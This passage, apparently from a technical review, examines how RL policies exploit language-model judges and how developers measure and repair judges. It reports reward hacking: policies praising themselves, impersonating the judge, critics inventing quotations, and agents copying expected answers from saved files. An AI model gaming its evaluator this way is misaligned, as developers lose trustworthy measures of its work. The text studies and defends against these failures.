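On each task, the policy first exploited the features that were most common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good work it accompanies. A feature that mostly appears in bad answers doesn't get that reinforcement. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to trust a short trial run, because self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear and did the most damage on both tasks, leaving the model worse than before training.

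The layout also spread much more slowly than the other features, even after the policy had discovered it. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it managed the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The policy never exploited blessings on the instruction task or the layout on the health task. Wang and colleagues think this was because those features were too rare there.

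A fixed bonus is cruder than a real judge's bias, and the score without the bonus also came from a language model. The experiment shows how a policy can exploit a known bias, but it doesn't measure how many biases like this an ordinary rubric judge has.

### When the policy exploits the rubric

A policy can exploit the judge's mistakes in applying a rubric or gaps in the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. They then used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the judge's verdicts.

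At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three checking models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. These figures are probably too low, because they leave out any mistake that at least one checking model also made.

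The stronger judge therefore reduced exploitation considerably. On HealthBench, the policy trained with it was still improving when training ended, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, policies learned to deceive the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, after at least 700 steps of a different kind of training, so the lack of a trend here may not last in longer runs.

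Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, read claims into answers that never made them, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Splitting compound criteria might prevent some mistakes of the first kind, but the other two kinds come from how the judge reads the answer.

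Even if every verdict had been correct, the rubrics would still have had gaps. On medical questions, the three checking models preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

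The weighting of the criteria is a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on being correct or on leaving something out. A longer answer therefore has more chances to earn points and loses few for the errors it adds. The policy's answers did grow longer and contain more false claims, but the team did not train with differently balanced rubrics, so this is only a correlation. The ratings without a rubric also come from language models, but a simple preference for length would have favoured the trained policy, whose answers were longer.

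Even here, training with a stronger judge did less damage. Overall quality on medical questions fell by 0.95 points with gpt-oss-120b as the judge and by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini.

### Revising the rubric during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover habits that the policy develops later, so some researchers change the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Rezaei and colleagues draw new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers, and *DR Tulu* trains a research assistant with rubrics that evolve during training. Wang and colleagues also regard changing rubrics and explicit prohibitions as ways to reduce reward hacking. Neither Mahmoud's team nor Wang's tested changing rubrics in its own experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues list this as a next step, along with adding more criteria that penalise errors.

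Revising a rubric can close a gap only after a person or model has noticed it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who saw policies write long evaluations of their own work to influence the judge and proposed criteria to counter this. Liu and colleagues had written rules against such tricks into their judge's prompt, based on early trials, but the policies found a trick that got past them. Adding rules against that specific trick did not stop gpt-oss-120b from accepting it.

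New criteria can also do harm if they are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the meaning of the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out caused a much gentler decline.

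## Giving the judge independent evidence: its own answer, fixed checks and a critic

A policy can fool a judge partly because the judge has little evidence besides the answer itself. Developers can make the judge work out its own answer before comparing, let fixed checks such as unit tests overrule the judge, or reward a critic for finding flaws. All three add evidence from outside the answer, but that evidence can also be wrong.

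### Answering before comparing

In commit-first judging, the judge writes its own final answer, compares it with the policy's, and accepts only if the two match. Zhou tested this with the policy's answer still visible in the prompt. Zhou also tested blind solving, in which the judge solves the problem without ever seeing the policy's answer, and that answer is accepted if and only if the two final answers match.

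This rule produces the ceiling on the FPR described earlier. Let e be the judge's error rate on the questions that the policy gets wrong, and let m be the probability that the two give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes a mistake and the mistakes coincide, so

FPR = e × m

Since m is at most 1, the FPR can't exceed e. If the judge reaches its answer independently of the policy's, e is its normal error rate on those questions, which a developer can measure without showing the judge any proposed answers. If the judge's answer shifts towards the proposed one, e rises, and so does the upper limit on the FPR.

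The FPR falls further below the ceiling when a question has more possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so m is 1 and the FPR equals e. A numerical problem has many, so two wrong answers seldom match. The judge's error rate e must also be measured on the problems the policy fails. A judge that solves 90% of all problems might solve only 60% of those, which would make the ceiling 0.40 rather than 0.10.

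For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the ceiling is about 0.07. Its FPR was 0.719 when it was only told to solve each problem first, but fell to 0.012 when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The sample had only 128 questions, so an FPR of 0.012 means about one wrong answer accepted. Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much, with J rising from 0.08 to 0.91. On all 1,319 test problems, blind solving gave Qwen3-4B an FPR of about 0.01 and a TPR of 0.97.

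Zhou then used blind solving as the training reward. Over three runs, Qwen3-4B accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas ordinary self-judging had raised its FPR to 0.89. Accuracy stayed about the same, but it had also hardly changed when Zhou trained on the answer key. The experiment therefore shows that blind solving can prevent an inflated pass rate, but it doesn't show that blind solving helps a policy learn. With Gemma-3-12B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, the FPR stayed at about 0.005 in all three runs. In that experiment, the solver could use 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so some of the improvement may come from having more tokens for reasoning.

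### When the judge's own answer is wrong

In blind solving, the judge grades against its own answer, so it rejects correct answers that it couldn't find itself. This loses the main advantage of using a judge, which is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In the Integration Bee experiment described earlier, GPT-4o's verdicts helped a policy solve problems that GPT-4o usually got wrong. A judge that had to commit to its own answer first would have rejected many of those solutions.

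The method also needs a judge and a policy that make different mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, the judge could reason but the policy could not. If the same model solved each problem in the same way in both roles, its wrong answers would often match. The reward would then mostly measure whether the model agrees with itself, which can entrench a common mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.67 to 0.96 between pairs of models on maths and programming tasks, which suggests that different models also tend to fail on the same problems. That raises e, although false acceptances become common only if the models also give the same wrong answers.

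Programs are harder to compare than numbers because two correct programs can look quite different. For the best-of-16 selection on LiveCodeBench, Zhou had each judge work out its own solution before judging. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the judge-truth gap for the selected programs fell from 0.378 to 0.227. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637. The more capable Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B.

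Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness in a much stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short Python programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round served as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from unit tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

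| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Commit-first judging, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the search had settled on a program that also merged intervals separated by a gap. Opus, the judge, noticed the line responsible and praised it. When Opus had to write its own solution before judging, that solution was correct and the problem disappeared. On the second task, Opus's solution accepted badly formed input. One run ended with programs that passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as that solution, about two-thirds.

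Gozel proposes asking a judge to solve the tasks before relying on this method. Opus solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task every time, and even with ordinary judging it accepted only 4 bad programs out of 96. The explanation fits Opus less well than Gozel suggests, because Opus usually failed the interval task and could easily have committed to a wrong answer there too. The study is also a small, single-author preprint, and two of its four tasks were too easy to show any effect.

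Gozel examined 24 default judge configurations from widely used evaluation packages, and none made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the proposed one. Developers therefore can't assume that their software does this. Nine of the configurations included an instruction to work through the problem with the proposed answer already in view. A similar instruction left the false positive rate at 0.719 in Zhou's study.

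### Checks that follow fixed rules

A unit test gives the same result however persuasive a program looks. In Gozel's experiment the tests stood beside the judge, each contributing half of the score, so a program that failed every test could still earn 0.5. A developer can instead put the check above the judge, so that an answer that fails it gets no reward whatever the judge decides. Then

combined FPR = share of wrong answers that pass the check × the judge's FPR on those answers

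If tests catch 80% of the wrong programs and the judge accepts 70% of the rest, the combined FPR is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14. Training can raise this rate, because the policy may move towards mistakes that the tests don't cover. If every wrong program passed the tests, the combined FPR would rise to 0.70. In Gozel's interval task, every program passed the visible tests, because none of the tests included an input on which the faulty program and a correct one gave different results.

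Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the use of fixed checks in commercial systems for reviewing contracts, legal compliance and code quality. This is a practitioner's account of several months of work, not a controlled experiment. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt to raise its score, and a language-model judge often helped determine that score. Wahi recorded eleven kinds of failure, in four classes:

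- **Judge bias.** A judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that leaked memory until it crashed. A human expert gave it 1.
- **Faulty scoring software.** The optimiser deleted a judge's entire rubric. The judge's replies then contained no readable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for each one. These were slightly closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, and the system adopted the broken prompt.
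- **Wrong labels.** A data-loading error marked a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. To agree with the label, the optimiser removed correct tax rules from the prompt.
- **Reward hacking.** Agents found the expected answers in saved files and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to the files, the same system scored 68.1%.

Wahi responded by making the judge's verdict advisory and letting fixed rules override it. The evaluated model runs without tools, so it can't search for the answers. One model proposes a change to the prompt and another reviews it, but neither can apply it. Fixed rules limit the size of each change, reject instructions to read files, and check that the new prompt still produces output in the right format. A change that fails any of these rules is rejected, even if the reviewer approves it. A change that passes must also not lower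 the measured pass rate on the training cases.

To detect misleading improvements, the system also hides some test cases from the optimiser when there are enough to divide. It includes a few other cases that no honest answer could pass. Wahi discovered their value by accident, when a faulty case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Only agents that had copied the expected answers passed it, so a perfect score indicated cheating.

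Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi counted 13 changes that these controls rejected or reversed. Six of them made the results worse after the language-model reviewer had approved them, and one of those six cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are the report's best evidence against leaving the decision to a reviewer that reads only the proposed text. The total of 13 is less reliable, since it includes the deleted rubric, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught, and two rejections that seem to have occurred because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the fixed rule did.

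Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, each result came from a single run, and all the models belonged to one family. Nobody outside the company can reproduce the work. The controls also leave much of the original problem in place, because a language-model judge still decided whether answers to free-form tasks passed. Wahi says three of the eleven failures have no mechanical remedy. One of them is a judge's poor sense of severity. In one case, the judge failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon.

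Four attempts to improve the code-quality judge by rewriting its rubric failed. Making it give its reasons before its score then raised its exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. But another model had supplied most of the reference scores, so the gain only partly reflects closer agreement with people.

### When the added evidence is wrong

An incorrect answer key can be worse than no key. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges deliberately false solutions to physics questions. The judges' average marking error was 29–60% of the available marks, compared with 4–12% when they had a correct solution or none. Many correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the false solution.

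Incomplete evidence can also make a judge miss faults it would otherwise catch. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether documents were current. When they had an incomplete record to consult, they missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning about the record, three of the four judges caught most or all of those faults again, but their earlier false alarms also returned. The test used only 24 pairs of documents, too few to measure small effects.

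A judge that has an answer key sometimes does better without seeing the question. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the prompt, so the judges could do little except compare the submitted answer with the key. On maths problems, this often eliminated the false positives that empty answers had caused. The team tested only two Qwen2.5 models this way and advises caution on general reasoning tasks.

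### A critic with the opposite reward

A critic can help when no fixed check exists and the judge can't solve the task. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models by having them debate in front of a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early experiment that assigned each model a side on reading-comprehension questions. In more recent work by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, one player writes a solution and the other tries to show that it is wrong.

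The same policy acts as both solver and critic. The solver writes a solution to a competition-style maths problem, and the critic reads it and writes a short critique. The frozen judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and critique and casts eight votes on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. Both roles update the policy's weights.

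The solver now has to convince the judge while an equally capable opponent argues against it. The judge only has to recognise a mistake when the critic points it out. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer from the debate, so Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the truth.

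On problems held back from training, peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic added and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that peak accuracy was higher with the critic than with the judge alone, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison used three runs with the judge alone, four with the critic and one with true answers.

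After the peak, accuracy declined with the judge alone but held steady with debate. Steady accuracy is worth more than a slightly higher maximum, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. In debate, the solver didn't learn to add such comments.

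The critic may not be the only reason accuracy was steadier. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so reward hacking might have taken longer to appear even without the critic. Still, other changes to the set-up did not help. When the judge compared two solutions at a time, the policy learned to exploit it even faster. Asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the decline steeper.

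Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, debate with a critic did better than the judge alone, and a rebuttal from the solver improved results further. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

### When the critic fools the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The main results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Even then, the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it. A word limit helps, but it also leaves less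 room to explain a subtle mistake.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve MATH problems and criticise solutions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training with the judge alone and training with true answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solver and then attacked in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

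The solver could improve while the judge got worse because the method compares rewards within a group, as GRPO does, so a critic that lowers every reward equally doesn't change which solutions training favours. Learning stops only when the critic wins so reliably that correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward. A lower TPR is therefore tolerable for a time, as long as J stays positive, but it would be a serious problem for a developer who wanted to use the judge's verdicts directly.

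Wells and colleagues call their results preliminary. They used one random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the judge alone. When the judge was stronger (the same model as the debaters), debate had no clear advantage. Kenton and colleagues point out that these problems were already easy for the starting policy, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The critic could also write up to 768 tokens per turn, far more than 150 words.

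It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. But an untrained critic did help in *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, which used best-of-N selection as a less compute-intensive stand-in for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the solutions and the critiques, and weaker open models served as judges. On programming problems and formal proofs, adding an ordinary prompted critic reduced the harm from selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest. Selecting the most effective critiques as well brought no measurable further gain. However, the main experiments covered just 28 questions, and selecting separately for each question can't produce a trick that works on all of them, whereas training can.

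### What the three repairs need

The judge's ability limits all three approaches in different ways. For example, a judge must understand a critic's valid objection to act on it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beat a one-sided adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

| | Commit-first judging | Fixed checks | Critic |
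|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A judge that can solve the task, and answers that can be matched | Someone to write correct tests, rules or keys | A critic that can find flaws, and a judge that can assess them |
| Main weakness | The judge and policy make the same mistake | The policy makes mistakes that the checks don't cover | The critic learns to mislead the judge |
| Tasks tested | School maths and short programs | Programs, contracts and compliance reviews | Competition maths, programs and logic |
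| Use on open-ended work | Little, unless the judge can commit to something other than an answer | Only for the parts that a rule can describe | Possible in principle, but untested in these training experiments |

A summary or a research report has no single final answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or to runnable tests before it reads the answer, but has not tried this. If an answer draws on a source document, the developer can at least show the judge that document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges with the source had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.775, equivalent to a J of 0.55. Without the source, none exceeded 0.587, or a J of about 0.17. These figures don't show what happens when a policy trains against such a judge.

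Debate fits open-ended work best because a critic can point out an unsupported claim or a missing argument without a reference answer. However, a false but persuasive objection may be harder to dismiss in open-ended work than in mathematics, where critics have already won with such objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on open-ended tasks, using a more powerful judge's verdicts as the ground truth. That test would need another safeguard, because the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against smaller reasoning judges also learned to deceive a stronger judge.

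## Measuring a judge's error rates and calibration before training

Even a repaired judge makes mistakes, and its error rate depends on the task, the prompt and the policy. A developer can measure these errors before using any verdict as a reward, by comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted labels. A poor result is a reason to stop. Because the test covers only answers the policy gives before training, a good result doesn't show that the judge will stay accurate once the policy optimises against it.

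### Drawing and labelling the sample

The measurement has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as correct, including how to treat incomplete answers and right answers with faulty reasoning.
2. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and length limit, and the rule for replies that contain no readable verdict.
3. Sample answers from the policy that is about to be trained, on questions like those in the training set.
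4. Have people or an exact checker label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, which might influence them.
5. Run the judge, then estimate the TPR from the correct answers and the FPR from the wrong ones, each with an interval, overall and by difficulty and type of answer.

The answers have to come from the policy itself because a judge's error rates on one model's answers don't carry over to another's. *Variation in Verification* found that Qwen2.5-72B had an FPR of 0.32 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 on those from Qwen3-32B.

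Unreadable replies can matter as much as wrong verdicts. *Variation in Verification* counts an unreadable reply as half an acceptance. Yang and colleagues found that their debate software had treated an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first answer. An audit should count unreadable replies the same way the training software does. If the software accepts by default and 10% of the replies to wrong answers are unreadable, the FPR is at least 0.10, even if every readable verdict is correct.

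Errors in the labels distort the FPR too. Suppose a judge has a true TPR of 0.95 and a true FPR of 0.05. If 5% of the answers labelled wrong are in fact correct, the judge accepts 95% of those, and the measured FPR almost doubles to 0.095. Automatic checkers can easily cause errors of this size. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit which found that 38.5% of the 226,000 answers a checker had rejected were correct. In another audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key.

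It therefore makes sense for a person to re-examine the answers that the judge accepted but that were labelled as incorrect. If the person re-examines only those answers, however, every correction lowers the judge's measured error rate. Adding a random sample of the other answers avoids this bias and keeps the person from guessing the judge's verdict.

People sometimes disagree about the right label. On a set of 200 graded answers to technical questions, Yang and colleagues found that the best judge's chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.62, compared with 0.56 for people. Once a judge reaches that level, a higher score on the same labels is weak evidence that it has improved.

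### How many labels the estimates need

A 95% interval for an error rate extends roughly this far on either side of the estimate:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

For the FPR, n is the number of wrong answers, since the correct ones contain no information about it. To estimate an FPR near 0.05 to within 0.03, a developer needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.03², or about 200 wrong answers. A better policy gets fewer answers wrong, so someone has to label more of them to find 200 wrong ones.

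| Expected FPR | Margin | Wrong answers needed | Labels if 20% of answers are wrong | Labels if 60% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±0.03 | 200 | 1,000 | 340 |
| 0.20 | ±0.05 | 250 | 1,230 | 410 |
| 0.50 | ±0.10 | 100 | 480 | 160 |
| 0.50 | ±0.05 | 380 | 1,920 | 640 |

The margin of error for J is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the two rates' variances. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the judge accepted 38 of 40 correct answers and 30 of 60 wrong ones, so J is 0.45 with a margin of 0.14. That sample is too small to distinguish a fairly good judge from a poor one.

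The formula fails when the judge accepts no wrong answers, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true FPR is r, the chance of seeing no false positives in n wrong answers is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A judge that accepts none of 300 wrong answers could therefore still have an FPR of 1%. In a training run that grades nine million answers, half of them wrong, a judge with that FPR would reward about 45,000 wrong answers.

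All these figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. Its errors on several answers to the same question usually aren't, because whatever misleads it about one answer may mislead it about the others. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to one question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. If a judge's errors were as strongly correlated, 200 wrong answers from 25 questions would give only as much information as 200 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 42, independent ones, and the margin in the table's first row would grow from 0.03 to about 0.07. With a limited budget for labels, it is better to label one answer to each of many questions than many answers to a few.

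Jain and colleagues spent an estimated 200 person-hours labelling the output of five models in the Python-feedback experiment. They suggest concentrating on items that judges disagree on. That may help in estimating a model's accuracy, but it is a bad way to measure leniency, because all 14 judges accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback in the experiment, and a sample of disagreements would contain none of it.

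### Separating easy and hard questions

Pooled error rates can make a useless judge look good. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of answers to easy questions and 30% of answers to hard ones, whether or not they are correct. The policy gets 90% of the easy questions right and 10% of the hard ones.

| Questions | Policy's accuracy | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
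| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 0.885 | 0.365 | 0.52 |

The pooled J of 0.52 reflects only the judge's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it would learn nothing from these verdicts.

Real judges behave differently on easy and hard questions. *Variation in Verification* sorted problems into four groups by how often 15 models solved them. The TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while the TNR showed no consistent trend. Judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and that answer was more likely to be wrong on hard problems. In the hardest group, the judge had made such a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. The main patterns were the same when the paper sorted problems by a difficulty estimate that needs no labels.

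Error rates can differ just as much between types of answers. In the trivia test described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo caught nearly all the answers that named the wrong thing but missed most of those that were too vague, so an average of the two rates would describe neither type. But dividing the sample makes each estimate less precise. If 200 wrong answers fall into five equal types, each has 40, and even a type with no observed false positives could have a true FPR of about 7%. A developer therefore has to choose a few important types in advance and collect enough wrong answers of each.

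### From the pass rate to true accuracy

Once the error rates are known, a developer can estimate the policy's accuracy on new answers from the pass rate alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It inverts the pass-rate formula derived earlier:

true accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

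If a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 passes 54% of answers, then (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 40%, of the answers are correct. The judge's pass rate overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%. The threshold is FPR / (FPR + FNR), the accuracy at which wrong answers passed and correct answers failed are equal in number.

The corrected figure has three sources of uncertainty: the pass rate p, measured on n answers, the FPR, measured on m₀ wrong answers, and the TPR, measured on m₁ correct ones. If a is the corrected accuracy, its variance is approximately

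[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

Dividing by J² makes the correction very uncertain for a weak judge. If the error rates in the example come from 200 labelled answers (120 wrong and 80 correct) and the pass rate from 1,000 more, the margin is about 11 points on either side of 40%. Even unlimited verdicts would reduce it only to 9 points. If the developer ignored the judge and counted the correct answers among the 200, the margin would be 7 points.

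Lee and colleagues work out when the judge's verdicts are worth using for this purpose. In large samples, a judge with equal error rates in both directions needs a J of at least 0.71 to beat direct counting, and then only if the accuracy is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' answers, met the condition for their comparison, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. In a separate test on Chatbot Arena, the correction removed nearly all of the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six models' win rates, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

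The correction is most useful when accuracy changes but the judge's error rates do not. Suppose the same judge, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, is tested on a policy with 70% accuracy. The pass rate is 72%, two points too high. On harder questions, accuracy falls to 40% and the pass rate to 54%. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a popular method, subtracts the earlier two-point error and gives 52%. Another method uses the earlier rates at which accepted and rejected answers were correct, 87.5% and 25%, and gives 59%. The inverted formula gives the correct 40% because it requires only that the TPR and FPR stay the same.

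### Estimating many judges and models at once

Jain and colleagues extend this idea to the 14 models in their experiment by applying the pass-rate formula to every combination of a model that wrote feedback and a model that judged it. This gives 196 pass rates from which to estimate 42 unknowns: 14 accuracies, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs. The pass rates alone don't determine the unknowns, even though there are more of them. For example, pass rates of 54% and 72% could come from two models with accuracies of 40% and 70% and a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, or from two models with accuracies of 54% and 72% and a perfect judge. Adding more judges doesn't remove the ambiguity, because their error rates can shift in the same way.

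The method therefore needs some models with human labels. It fits values to the pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the labelled accuracies and the error rates measured on the labelled feedback. Departures from the TNR count ten times as much as departures from the TPR, because the judges' main weakness was accepting invalid feedback.

Without any labelled models, the largest error in estimated accuracy averaged 15.8 points. One labelled model was enough to match the best vote among the judges. With five labelled models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. That figure is less impressive given that five of the six models had accuracies between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's accuracy as the average of the other five would have given an average error of only 2.3 points.

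Jain and colleagues also assume that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every model it judges, which they call a strong assumption. Qwen2.5-72B's results with Llama and Qwen answers show that this assumption can fail badly when models differ widely in ability.

Even an exact correction of the average would not fix individual rewards. In the example with a 54% pass rate, 36 of every 100 answers pass and are correct, while 18 pass and are wrong. The correction gives the number of wrong answers that pass but doesn't identify them, so each still earns the same reward as a correct answer in training.

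### Whether scores match the chance of being correct

Some judges return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. The score is calibrated if, among answers scored 0.8, about 80% are correct. To check this, a developer groups the labelled answers by score and compares each group's average score with its share of correct answers. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Here is an example with 1,000 answers:

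| Judge's score | Answers | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 250 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 20% | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.185

Real judges can be much more overconfident than this imaginary one. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an expected calibration error of 0.39 to 0.47 for GPT-4o, depending on the method used to obtain its confidence, and 0.65 to 0.74 for the smaller Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o's stated confidence was mostly between 90% and 100%, while its accuracy was far lower.

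Recalibration replaces each score with the share of answers with that score in the labelled sample that were correct. In the example, 0.95 becomes 0.75, 0.70 becomes 0.50 and 0.30 becomes 0.20, and the ECE on this sample falls to zero. To test the new scores fairly, the developer needs labels that weren't used to fit them.

A low ECE doesn't make a judge useful. In the example, 60.5% of all the answers are correct, so a judge that gave every answer a score of 0.605 would also have an ECE of zero, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), also depends on how well the scores separate the two. Lower is better, and it is 0.235 for the original scores, 0.199 after recalibration and 0.239 for the constant score.

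Recalibration also leaves the order of the answers unchanged as long as higher scores stay higher, so best-of-N would still select the same answer, even if it is wrong and the judge scored a correct one lower.

### Calibration when accuracy changes

A calibrated score can become misleading even if the judge behaves exactly as before. For an accept-or-reject judge, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

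accuracy × TPR / (accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR)

If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers (its TPR) and 30% of incorrect ones (its FPR), an accepted answer has an 88% chance of being correct when the policy is right 70% of the time, and a 44% chance when the policy is right 20% of the time. Between these two cases, the chance that a rejected answer is correct falls from 14% to 2%.

Suppose a developer recalibrates this judge on the first set of answers, so that an accepted answer is given a 0.88 probability of being correct and a rejected one 0.14. The ECE is then zero on the first set but 0.26 on the second, though the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on both. A developer who audits on easy questions and trains on hard ones will be far too confident in the accepted answers.

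If the error rates are the same, the developer can calculate what share of accepted answers in the second set are correct. The pass rate on that set is 43%, so the inverted formula gives an accuracy of (0.43 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 20%, which leads to the 44%. But a change of task or policy often alters the error rates as well. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a recalibration fitted on one task works on another, and treats failure to transfer as a problem that can arise without any optimisation against the judge.

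### Intervals around a rating

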